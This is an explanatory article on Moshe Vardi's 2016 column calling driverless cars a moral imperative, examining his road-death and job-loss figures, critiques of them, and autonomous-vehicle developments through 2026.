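# Moshe Vardi's "The Moral Imperative of Artificial Intelligence" and driverless cars

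## Vardi's views on automation before the column, 2011 to early 2016

"The Moral Imperative of Artificial Intelligence" is a one-page column by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. It appeared in May 2016 in *Communications of the ACM*, the flagship magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computing. Vardi argued that computing professionals had a duty to develop driverless cars, because such cars would save lives, and a duty to face the harm to people who would lose their jobs. He had already made most of these points publicly in essays, talks and interviews since 2012.

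Vardi is a logician who has taught at Rice University in Houston since 1993. His main field is automated reasoning, which the Baker Institute's biography, *Moshe Vardi*, classes as a branch of artificial intelligence (AI). Its programs draw logical conclusions, for example to check that a chip or a piece of software does what its designers specified. By early 2016 he had written or co-written more than 500 technical articles, according to Rice University (2016), in *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?*

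Vardi edited *Communications of the ACM* from 2008 to 2017. In the magazine's interview *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, he recalled that after the dot-com crash people worried that computing jobs were moving abroad. John White, the ACM's chief executive, asked him to help lead a study of the issue. The report came out in 2006, and White then recruited him as editor. As editor, Vardi wrote the editor's letter, a signed opinion piece of about a page that presents no new research and has room for only a few figures. The May 2016 column is a letter of this kind.

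### Watson and the question about work

Vardi dates his concern about the social effects of AI to 2011, when Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* In Vardi and Steffen (2025), *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, he contrasted the match with the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue computer in the late 1990s. Researchers had expected the chess result for many years, but Watson's win surprised him. He began to suspect that AI was closer than people thought, and he grew more worried as he considered the consequences. He has since called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The notes to a podcast interview, *Moshe Vardi (Part 1) on social implications of technology*, also describe Watson's win as the key event.

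Watson's win was surprising partly because *Jeopardy!* clues cover any topic and often rely on puns, so a player has to work out what a clue is asking before looking for an answer. Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Andrew McAfee described Watson's method in their book *Race Against the Machine*, part of which appears in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012). The computer analyzed the clue, ran several searches over hundreds of millions of documents, and drew three to five hundred candidate answers from the results. It then gathered further evidence for each candidate, scored them all in parallel, and merged the scores into a ranking with a level of confidence. Watson finished with more than three times the winnings of its nearest human rival.

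Vardi's first widely read article on automation, "The Consequences of Machine Intelligence", appeared in *The Atlantic* in 2012. He said in *A World Without Work*, an interview for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that the magazine had originally asked him for an article on the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He ended his draft with the possible effect of automation on jobs. The editor thought little of the Turing material and asked him to write about jobs instead. The published article drew 50,000 hits in three months, which Vardi compared with the roughly 37,000 citations his academic work had collected in about 37 years.

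The essay's subtitle asked what humans will do if machines can do almost any work that humans can, a question Vardi repeated for years. Nextgov's *The consequences of machine intelligence* (2012) reproduces the subtitle and the essay's opening. Vardi also wrote that productivity growth driven by technology now seemed to be "at least a major factor" in the loss of millions of jobs, which most commentators blamed on the Great Recession. Chopra quoted this passage in *if machines do all the work what will humans do* (2012). After one of Vardi's early talks on automation and labor, somebody told him to stop giving them because they would be bad for funding.

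### The 2015 column on the middle class

In February 2015 Vardi took issue with the MIT labor economist David Autor in his editor's letter in *Communications of the ACM*, "Is Information Technology Destroying the Middle Class?" Autor had presented a paper the previous summer at the annual meeting of the world's central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, concluding that journalists and experts overstated how far machines were replacing human labor. Newspapers reported this with relief, but Vardi thought they had read only half of the paper.

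The half they passed over concerned job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid work while middle-paid work shrinks. Autor attributes this to the tasks that different jobs involve. Much office and factory work follows routines that a programmer can write down, so computers take it over. Low-paid work often involves dealing with people or moving around cluttered places, which machines did badly. Professional and managerial work needs judgment, and computers make the people who do it more productive. Autor found the pattern in the United States and in 16 European Union countries. Between 1979 and 2007, wages rose steadily for professional, technical and managerial workers and stagnated for those in the middle. People who had lost middle-income jobs also competed for low-paid ones, which held wages down there.

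Autor was nonetheless optimistic about the long run and expected the economy and the workforce to adjust. He argued in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that polarization was unlikely to continue very far into the future. He reasoned that as computers take over the routine part of work, the human part (problem-solving, adaptability, creativity) becomes more valuable. Vardi ended his letter by betting "on disruption rather than on equilibrium and adjustment".

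Vardi based the bet on AI's record. Progress over the previous 50 years had been dramatic, so he thought it reasonable to expect as much from the next 50. This is an extrapolation about technology, and the letter offers no economic analysis to counter Autor's. But it does bear on Autor's optimism, which depends on there being enough work that machines do badly for people to move into. The dispute is about how long there will be enough. Vardi thought a major displacement of human labor unlikely within ten years, and considered it only risky to rule one out over 50.

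### Polanyi's paradox and the case of driving

Autor used the term "Polanyi's paradox", after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, for the obstacle to automation that had so far protected much human work. People know how to do many things that they cannot fully explain, so programmers cannot write down all the rules for doing them. Autor also pointed to a way around this, which is to let a machine infer the rules from examples of people doing the task. In his letter, Vardi gave this workaround as the reason not to rely on the obstacle.

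Economists had used driving as an example of a task behind that barrier. In *The Future of Work*, an essay of about 2015 for the magazine *Pacific Standard*, Vardi recalled that in 2004 economists had thought driving unlikely to be automated soon. He named nobody, but the description fits Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, whose book *The New Division of Labor* came out in June of that year, according to an interview of the same title by Bautz (2004). They arranged tasks along a spectrum, with arithmetic at one end, because it consists of applying known rules, and driving a truck through traffic at the other. The driver handles a constant stream of sights, sounds and physical sensations, and a left turn across oncoming traffic depends on so many factors that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the full set of rules.

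A race that year seemed to prove them right. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set driverless vehicles a 150-mile route in the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered less than eight miles. A year later, a Stanford University vehicle won the next race by driving more than 100 miles on a desert trail it had not driven before. To Vardi, this showed how quickly expert judgments about the limits of machines could become outdated.

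The 2005 race is weaker evidence than he made it, because a desert trail has no left turn across oncoming traffic, the case Levy and Murnane had chosen. DARPA's 2007 contest bears more directly on their claim, since it took place in an urban setting where vehicles had to obey traffic rules. So does Google's announcement in October 2010 that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 miles with minor inputs from the person behind the wheel. Google's engineers had combined detailed map data with cameras, radar and laser sensors. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the challenge "has largely been met". The two mileage figures suggest more caution, because for nearly all of the distance a person was ready to step in and sometimes had to.

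Driving also mattered to the argument about polarization. Autor held that work involving physical movement in unpredictable surroundings was safe from automation for the time being, and driving is that kind of work. If a computer could drive, displaced factory and office workers would lose one of the jobs they might move into.

In December 2015 Vardi presented the economic side of his case at the Ada Lovelace Symposium in Oxford, in a talk that became Vardi (2016), *Humans, machines, and the future of work*. From the 1950s to about 1980, productivity, output, employment and household income in the United States had risen together. After that, productivity and output kept growing while private employment and median income flattened. Manufacturing output rose as manufacturing jobs fell, and Vardi noted that such jobs had more recently fallen in China too, to answer the objection that they had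 simply moved there. He also cited a finding that only 0.5% of the American labor force in 2010 worked in industries that had not existed in 2000. His charts clearly show the divergence, but it is harder to tell from them alone whether machines caused it, since trade, the decline of unions and tax policy were changing over the same years.

Vardi answered the argument that new technology has always created new jobs with an imagined conversation between two horses at the start of the twentieth century. One fears the motor car and the other is confident that new jobs for horses will turn up, but horse employment peaked in 1915. Vardi argued that the past might be a poor guide because engineers were now trying to build machines that could outdo people at almost everything. He also thought that societies had needed at least 200 years to adapt fully to the industrial revolution, and doubted that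 they could manage a comparable change in a few decades.

### The AAAS talk of February 2016

These ideas reached a much larger audience on February 14, 2016, when Vardi spoke in Washington at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Rice University's announcement included the forecast that made the headlines, that within 30 years machines would be able to do almost any job a human can. It also raised the question of whether the global economy could adapt to unemployment of more than 50%.

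The second number is less drastic than it sounds, and the announcement posed it as a question. GeekWire, reporting from the session, explained that Vardi meant the labor force participation rate rather than the official unemployment rate. The official rate, just under 5% at the time, counts only people who are looking for work. The participation rate was 62.4%, so more than 37% of working-age Americans were already outside the labor force because of disability, discouragement, lack of need or some other reason. That share would have to rise by about 12 percentage points to reach one half. This would be a severe change, but a surprisingly small one if machines could do nearly everything that people do.

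Vardi used driving as an example, saying that about 10% of American jobs involve operating a vehicle and that most of them would disappear. The 10% includes everyone who drives as part of their job, a far larger group than those whose main task is driving. A plumber with a self-driving van, for example, would still have pipes to repair. Zillman (2016), in *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work*, reported that Vardi also wanted politicians and presidential candidates to address job polarization, and that he complained that automation was "nowhere on the radar screen" in an election year.

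Other speakers shared some of the alarm. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said he would have been less concerned five years earlier, before software became so much better at seeing and hearing. He considered the problems of computer vision "90 percent solved". Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, proposed that a tenth of the funding for AI systems go to studying their effects on society.

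### "A moral imperative"

The following week, Vardi gave the Huffington Post an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Millions Of Lives*, that closely resembles the May column. He said that about 1.25 million people a year die in car accidents worldwide, that human error causes "something like 95 percent" of the accidents, and that automated driving could therefore save about a million lives a year. He rounded down from 95% of 1.25 million, which is about 1.19 million. The estimate assumes that automated cars would avoid every fatal crash that human error now causes, would add none of their own, and would replace human drivers in every country.

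Vardi said that automation would eliminate millions of jobs in the United States alone, and that some of the displaced workers would find no others, as had happened to many people in manufacturing. But with so many lives at stake, he said, "it is a moral imperative to deploy the technology". He did not work out how to weigh preventing deaths against the loss of livelihoods. He treated the deaths as decisive and the job losses as a problem for public policy.

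Vardi floated the idea of a basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to every citizen or resident on top of their other income. He described it to ASME as an idea with conservative roots, associated with the economist Milton Friedman. The state would abolish its welfare programs and the bureaucracy that decides who qualifies, and would pay everyone enough to live on. He gave the example of $20,000 a year for everyone, including millionaires.

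Vardi did not believe that money could make up for the loss of work. In *Pacific Standard* he had called work "essential to human well-being" and compared a population living on subsidies to Rome's, which was given free bread and entertainment. He told ASME that people define themselves by what they do. On this view, a basic income would replace a truck driver's wages, but the driver would still have to find something to do all day. Vardi had no answer to this and said that nobody else had one.

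Vardi was much less worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten humanity than he was about the threat to jobs, which he considered imminent. He told the Huffington Post that talk of a threat to humanity was "fear-mongering" for now, though it might make sense in 25 years.

### How soon driving would change

Vardi gave several dates for automated driving in these years.

| Where | Forecast | Approximate date implied |
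|---|---|---|
| Vardi, *Pacific Standard*, about 2015 | Human driving on public roads quaint, perhaps illegal, in 30 years | 2045 |
| Zillman, on the AAAS talk, February 2016 | Driving entirely autonomous in 25 years | 2041 |
| GeekWire, on the same talk | Driving a hobby, and illegal on ordinary streets, in 25 to 30 years | 2041 to 2046 |
| ASME, about 2016 | Driverless cars arriving in the next 10 years | 2026 |

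The first three forecasts agree fairly well. They concern the end of the change, when people no longer drive on ordinary roads, and the shift from 30 years to 25 is too small to mean much. The forecast to ASME concerns the start of the change. A technology can arrive in ten years and still take another fifteen or more to replace the old one, and Vardi gave the Huffington Post reasons to expect a slow transition. Human drivers have trouble anticipating what driverless cars will do and crash into them. American traffic laws typically require a moving vehicle to have a driver, and most of them are state laws, so legislators would have to rewrite them state by state. Liability rules would also need attention. He expected the process to be "long, slow and agonizing".

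Vardi's forecasts of job losses are harder to fit into this timetable. In February 2015 he thought a major displacement of labor was unlikely within a decade. About a year later he told ASME that driverless cars would come within a decade and that millions of people would lose their jobs to them, but he did not say how soon after the cars arrived this would happen. The May 2016 column used the shorter of his two time frames, predicting that the technical problems of driving would be solved within ten years.

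## The argument of the May 2016 column and the objections to it

Vardi began his column in *Communications of the ACM* with AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. On March 12, 2016, AlphaGo had won its third straight game of Go against the champion Lee Se-dol, and so won their five-game match. The argument he built on this news has six steps.

1. AlphaGo relies partly on a learned "intuition" that nobody wrote down as rules. Machine learning therefore offers a way around Polanyi's paradox, which some labor economists had treated as a limit on automation.
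2. Economists had argued in 2004 that the paradox would protect driving. Technology companies and carmakers are now working hard on automated driving, and Vardi expects a solution to the technical problems "in the coming decade", which means by about 2026.
3. About 1.25 million people die in car accidents each year, and human error causes over 90% of the accidents. Automated driving could save over a million lives a year.
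4. Close to 10% of American jobs involve operating a vehicle, and most of these jobs will disappear. Manufacturing is the precedent: its output is at a record high, but it employs fewer people than in 1947.
5. "In the balance, life saving and injury prevention must take precedence". There is therefore a moral imperative to develop and deploy automated driving.
6. The solution to the labor problem will be "sociopolitical" rather than technical. Computing professionals have a second moral imperative, to acknowledge the harm their technology does and to look for remedies with social scientists.

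The philosopher Don Howard had already argued that driverless cars were a moral imperative because they would save lives. His essay *Robots on the Road*, from about 2013, cited 1.24 million road deaths a year. Howard considered any delay a moral failing and expected "no serious negative impact of any other kind". Vardi's column differs mainly in admitting that driverless cars would also do serious harm and in asking the people who build the technology to help deal with it.

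### From Go to the road

AlphaGo does support the first step, because it showed that a machine can acquire a skill its makers could not spell out. Vardi quotes Polanyi's own example of such a skill, which was driving a car.

A program's success at Go is much weaker evidence that driving would be solved soon. Go has a few fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A program can also practice against itself as often as its developers like without hurting anyone. On a road, a parked van can hide a child, other drivers break the rules, and mistakes made during practice can kill people. The policy research organization RAND explained in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) that driving software improves largely through experience in varied road conditions. Developers at the time had only small fleets with trained safety drivers, so this experience built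 up slowly.

AlphaGo's win therefore removed one reason for thinking that machines could not learn to drive, but gave little indication of how long the learning would take. Vardi supported his ten-year forecast only with the desert race of 2005 and the number of companies working on the problem. He was less definite about when the cars would be in use, writing that the technology "can be deployed in a decade or two".

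### A million lives a year

Vardi's estimate of lives saved is 90% of 1.25 million, or 1.125 million a year. It rests on the same assumptions as the similar figure in his Huffington Post interview, including the use of automated cars in every country. The 90% is also a share of crashes, but Vardi applies it to deaths, and fatal crashes may have a different mix of causes.

The column gives no source for the human-error share. The most likely source is a federal survey of American crashes from 2005 to 2007, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarized in *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). Investigators studied 5,470 crashes at the scene and assigned each one a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. In 94% of crashes, they assigned it to the driver. Recognition errors, such as inattention, made up 41% of these cases, and decision errors,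 such as driving too fast for the conditions, made up another 33%.

The summary states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a driver takes a badly lit bend too fast in the rain, hits a tree and dies, the critical reason is the driver's speed, even though better lighting or a roadside barrier might have prevented the death. The 94% figure therefore does not rule out a large role for roads and vehicles, and it does not measure how many crashes replacing human drivers would prevent.

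NHTSA itself used the number to promote automated vehicles. In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, called this use "dangerous" (Transport Topics, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). Safety advocates had complained for years that the statistic served as an excuse for rising crashes. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days (Streetsblog, *'It Ain't 94 Percent'*, 2022).

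The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes automation would prevent. As IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains, the researchers sorted more than 5,000 of the crashes by the kind of mistake involved and imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself. They assumed that better sensors would prevent the 23% of crashes due only to failures of perception. They also removed the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver, because computers do not drink or fall asleep, which brought the share of crashes prevented to about a third.

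Most of the other crashes involved mistakes such as misjudging a gap, following too closely or swerving badly. An automated car could make the same mistakes if its designers let it take the risks that people take. Speeding, illegal maneuvers and other planning errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes in the sample.

A consortium of self-driving companies and researchers replied that IIHS had wrongly limited the benefits to preventing crashes caused by perception errors and incapacitation. The consortium estimated that the cars could prevent 72% of crashes, according to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020). The disagreement is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because IIHS accepted that cars would prevent more crashes if their makers programmed them to put safety before speed and convenience. Whether companies would do so depends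 partly on demand, since passengers may not want a car that drives more slowly than they would.

The IIHS estimate of a third could also be too high, since it depends on sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at Duke University, said in Transport Topics' *Study: Autonomous Vehicles Won't Make Roads Completely Safe* that even this estimate gave the technology too much credit.

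The assumption that the cars will reach every country is the hardest to defend. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, criticized Tesla, General Motors and the head of Waymo, Google's driverless car company, for using the same 1.25 million deaths to promote their products. Developers were designing the cars for a handful of rich countries where roads have clear lane markings, curbs and traffic lights. Many roads in India are under repair or have no markings, and the chairman of the country's largest carmaker doubted that any such technology would work where drivers ignore the rules. Better software might eventually cope with such roads, but using the worldwide death toll to measure the cars' benefit assumes that it already can.

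The table shows how much depends on these two assumptions. The American rows use the 35,200 road deaths of 2015, the year before the column appeared.

| Where automated cars replace human drivers | Share of deaths prevented | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 90% | 1,125,000 |
| Worldwide | One third | About 417,000 |
| United States only | 90% | About 31,700 |
| United States only | One third | About 11,700 |

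If the share is a third rather than 90%, the cars would still save 417,000 people a year, and Vardi's conclusion would hardly change. Limiting the estimate to the United States matters much more, since the country has less than 3% of the world's road deaths. The column counts lives worldwide but jobs only in the United States. A like-for-like comparison sets between 12,000 and 32,000 American lives a year against the American jobs. That is still a strong argument for the technology, but no longer so strong that the harms hardly need examining.

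### How many jobs

The column's figure of close to 10% is a fair estimate of the share of American workers who drive on the job. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in 2017, counted 15.5 million workers in 2015 in occupations that automated vehicles could affect, or about one in nine. But only 3.8 million of them had driving jobs, such as driving a truck, bus or taxi. The other 11.7 million drove as part of other work, such as repairing equipment or caring for people at home.

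Vardi expected most of the jobs in the larger group to disappear, which would be more than 7.5 million, or about twice the number of driving jobs in the country. The prediction could come true only if millions of people who drive to other work also lost their jobs. Automated driving might well make those workers more productive instead, by freeing their time on the road.

A more defensible upper limit on job losses is the 3.8 million driving jobs, held by a little under 3% of American workers. This still fits the column's phrase "millions of jobs", and the losses would fall on people with few similar jobs to move into. The figure excludes drivers who keep their jobs at lower pay, a harm that Bailey and Erickson expected for truck drivers.

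### Lives on both sides

Just before step five, Vardi himself suggested that job losses can kill. He cited the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who had found rising death rates among middle-aged white Americans, and wrote that the loss of millions of jobs to automation "may explain" the finding. This makes step five harder to accept than it would be if it weighed lives only against income.

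The column overstates the length of the rise in mortality, which it puts at 25 years. Case and Deaton (2015), in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans*, described an increase between 1999 and 2013. They calculated that 96,000 fewer white Americans aged 45 to 54 would have died in those years if the group's death rate had stayed at its 1998 level. They did not single out automation in their later work. They proposed a mixture of changing social norms, poor health and a worsening labor market, according to the review *Qualitative evidence for the determinants of deaths of despair*. The review also notes that deaths of despair (those from drugs, alcohol and suicide) are now more common among Black Americans than white Americans, and most common among Native Americans.

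Better evidence for Vardi's suggestion came later. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) studied the spread of industrial robots in the United States from 1993 to 2007. Places that adopt robots may differ in other ways that affect health, so the researchers used variation in automation that came from outside the local economy. They found that automation raised death rates for men and women aged 45 to 54. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men in this age group and four more per 100,000 women, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

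This changes the moral question, because both road crashes and job losses now involve deaths. By a rough calculation, if all 3.8 million US driving jobs disappeared and automated cars prevented only a third of road deaths, the job losses would have to cause about 300 extra deaths a year for every 100,000 displaced drivers to cancel out the lives saved. If the cars prevented 90% of road deaths, the number would be more than 800. The robot study cannot show whether job loss would cause that many extra deaths among drivers, because its figures cover everyone in an age group, most of whom had not lost a job to a robot.

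The cars would also go on saving lives every year, while the harm from a single wave of job losses should fade as displaced drivers find other work or retire. Even on the American figures alone, deployment therefore probably still prevents more deaths than it causes. But this conclusion depends on estimates that could turn out differently, whereas Vardi presents the precedence of life as if it settled the matter. Comparing total deaths also leaves out who bears the harm, since a truck driver who dies of an overdose after losing a job does not benefit from the crashes that other people avoid.

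Public policy affects the number of deaths too. O'Brien and colleagues found that more generous state unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, softened automation's effect on deaths among middle-aged men, especially suicides and overdoses. Similarly, a University of Pittsburgh study found more drug and alcohol deaths in American areas with more robots but no such increase in Germany, where robots had not caused disruptive job losses, according to sciencenews.dk's *automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers*. If these findings carry over to drivers, the second duty in Vardi's column is also partly a duty to save lives.

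A version of the column in the Houston Chronicle omits the sentence that gives precedence to saving lives and applies the words "moral imperative" to the labor problem. Vardi thus calls for social action in the newspaper, while in the magazine, whose readers are mostly computing professionals, he argues for a duty both to build the cars and to deal with the consequences.

### The deployment threshold

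The column calls for deploying automated cars without specifying how safe they must be first. Its estimate of lives saved applies to cars that make no fatal errors, but the first cars on sale would make some. Whether there is a duty to deploy them depends on whether it is better to release a car that is slightly safer than a human driver or to wait for a much safer one.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled this choice for RAND. In one of their scenarios, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in the United States in 2020. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles traveled. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more and adopt them faster, so the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years. But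 by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, about half a million fewer than in the first scenario.

In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long term than waiting. One reason is that waiting leaves more years of human driving. The other is that they assumed the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could make the cars nearly as safe through simulation and small test fleets, waiting would cause fewer additional deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

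RAND's model supports Vardi's call to deploy, but on a different timescale. Its estimate of 1.1 million lives saved is an American total over 50 years, an average of 22,000 a year, and most of the savings come late because people replace their cars slowly. Vardi's figure of a million a year applies only once the switch to driverless cars is complete.

Kalra thought the right time to release the cars was probably somewhere between when they became slightly better than the average driver and when they became nearly perfect. Kalra did not recommend releasing them as soon as they beat the average driver, because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life.

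A German government commission set a low threshold in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report for the transport ministry. Its code, as quoted by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), rules out licensing automated systems unless they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. A summary, *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017), describes automated driving as "an ethical imperative" once the systems cause fewer accidents than people. Vardi's conclusion is similar, but his column leaves out this condition.

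The condition is hard to apply. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that automated vehicles, and transportation in general, had no standard definition of safety. A car might have fewer crashes per mile but worse ones, or do well only in good weather. RAND likewise found no accepted method for showing, before a car was in wide use, that it was safer than a human driver. Regulators who accepted the German rule would still have to choose a measure of safety, and a car could pass on one and fail on another.

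### Other ways to prevent road deaths

Vardi wrote that it was hard to think of any other computing technology that could do so much good in a decade or two. Comparing automated driving with other computing technologies makes sense in a magazine for computing professionals, but the comparison leaves out other ways of preventing road deaths.

Bailey and Erickson made that comparison their main objection to the industry's safety argument. Total road deaths in the United States peaked in 1972 and then fell without AI, thanks to seat belts, airbags, better road design and campaigns against drunk driving. They favored the "Safe System" approach, in which engineers accept that people will make mistakes and design roads so that those mistakes rarely kill. A roundabout, for example, slows traffic and removes the right-angle crossings where the worst collisions happen. Among 53 countries studied from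 1994 to 2015, those that had adopted the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines. Minnesota, an early adopter, cut its road deaths by 40% in ten years.

Countries that redesign their roads may also have stricter policing, newer cars and better hospitals, so the comparison probably overstates what the designs achieve alone. But redesigning roads can work in poor countries, where most of the deaths in Vardi's total occur and where automated cars would probably arrive last.

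Bailey and Erickson went too far in suggesting that such measures could bring road deaths close to zero without any AI. They relied on a plan to end American road deaths by 2050, but RAND's *The Road to Zero* gives automation a substantial part in that plan. In the plan's 2050 scenario, nearly all vehicles brake automatically, highly automated vehicles are widely used, roads are slower, and trauma care is better.

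These alternatives weaken the case for treating automated driving as the main answer to road deaths, especially for a government with a limited budget. They count less against the duty that Vardi placed on computing professionals, because those professionals can write driving software but seldom get to redesign a road.

### From building the cars to requiring them

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, the philosophers Bhargava and Berkey argue for a stronger duty than Vardi's, one that falls on drivers. They argue that driving oneself will become wrong once automated cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and impose less risk of death and injury on others.

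The argument starts from the claim that drunk driving is wrong because it puts other people at greater risk when the driver could travel more safely with little extra burden. Under the four conditions, a sober person who insisted on driving would be doing the same thing. Bhargava and Berkey consider even a 5 or 10% difference in risk significant. They accept that some people would lose the pleasure of driving, but argue that this cannot justify endangering others and that private tracks would remain available.

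They then compare automated cars with vaccines. They argue that the main reasons for letting a state require vaccination would also justify a ban on making and selling new cars that need a human driver. They do not want an immediate ban on driving, since many people could not afford to replace the car they own.

Their conditions are far more demanding than anything in Vardi's column. They have in mind cars that need no human attention under any circumstances, a higher standard than a driverless taxi that works in one city. None of the four conditions concerns people who lose their jobs, so meeting them would not address Vardi's labor problem.

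An essay from the North Dakota University System, *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?*, sets a stricter test. There would be a duty to use the technology only if no considerably better alternative could achieve the same ends and none would spread the risks much more fairly. The duty might therefore hold in a rich country with good roads but not in a poor one, where redesigning the roads could be a much better alternative. The essay also warns that handing over decisions to machines can weaken people's ability to make their own.

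Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German commission, likewise held that no one should be forced to give up control of their car, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. One can therefore accept a duty to make safer cars available without accepting a duty to ride in them. In his column, Vardi demands only that the technology be developed and deployed, although he had predicted elsewhere that human driving on ordinary roads would eventually become illegal.

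## Driverless cars, road deaths and driving jobs, 2016 to 2026

When Vardi's column appeared, driverless cars were still experimental. In March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to step in, was looking at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

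Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was already carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver when, in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. The backlash that Kalra had feared stopped Cruise but not the whole industry.

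Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), and provided more than half a million rides a week. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several large cities. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

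### The ten-year forecast

Whether Vardi was right to expect a technical solution by about 2026 depends on the conditions under which the cars must be able to drive. IIHS classes Waymo's cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive under all conditions, do not yet exist.

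Driverless cars are still limited on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, suspended them nationwide in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and gradually brought them back from late July. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways again after several entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) noted in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that even before the pause, Waymo had offered these rides in only five of its operating areas.

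The cars also still need people, and can request information from a remote worker when a situation is confusing. They made 161,824 such requests in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per 100 rides, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Driverless trucks are several years behind the taxis. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, is expanding its driverless freight business and introduced a second generation of trucks in July 2026 (Lockridge, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, 2026). Its competitor Kodiak still had a safety observer in the cab between Dallas and Houston in September. Kodiak said the observers were not having to take control and that it would remove them by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless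 Trucks*, 2026).

Vardi's forecast was about right for taxis on city streets in mild climates, but too early for driving in general. His looser prediction, that the technology could be deployed "in a decade or two", has already come true on a small scale.

His reason for optimism, AlphaGo's success with machine learning, holds up less well. Machine learning has proved essential, and Waymo has gradually replaced many specialized models with fewer, larger ones. But Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that systems that learn to steer directly from raw sensor data could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo also relies on detailed maps and on laser and radar sensors as well as cameras. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that this argument suits a company with a 15-year head start, and that rapid progress in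 AI could still prove it wrong.

### Three serious crashes where 58 were expected

The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo's own data. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95%.

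If 55 fewer crashes than expected is a 95% reduction (94.8% before rounding), the expected number was about 58 and Waymo's cars had three. The rates for each city suggest that two were in the Bay Area and one was in Phoenix.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
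| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three is a small number and could easily have been one or seven by chance, but chance cannot explain the gap between three and the benchmark of 58. If that benchmark is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction is about 85% to 99%.

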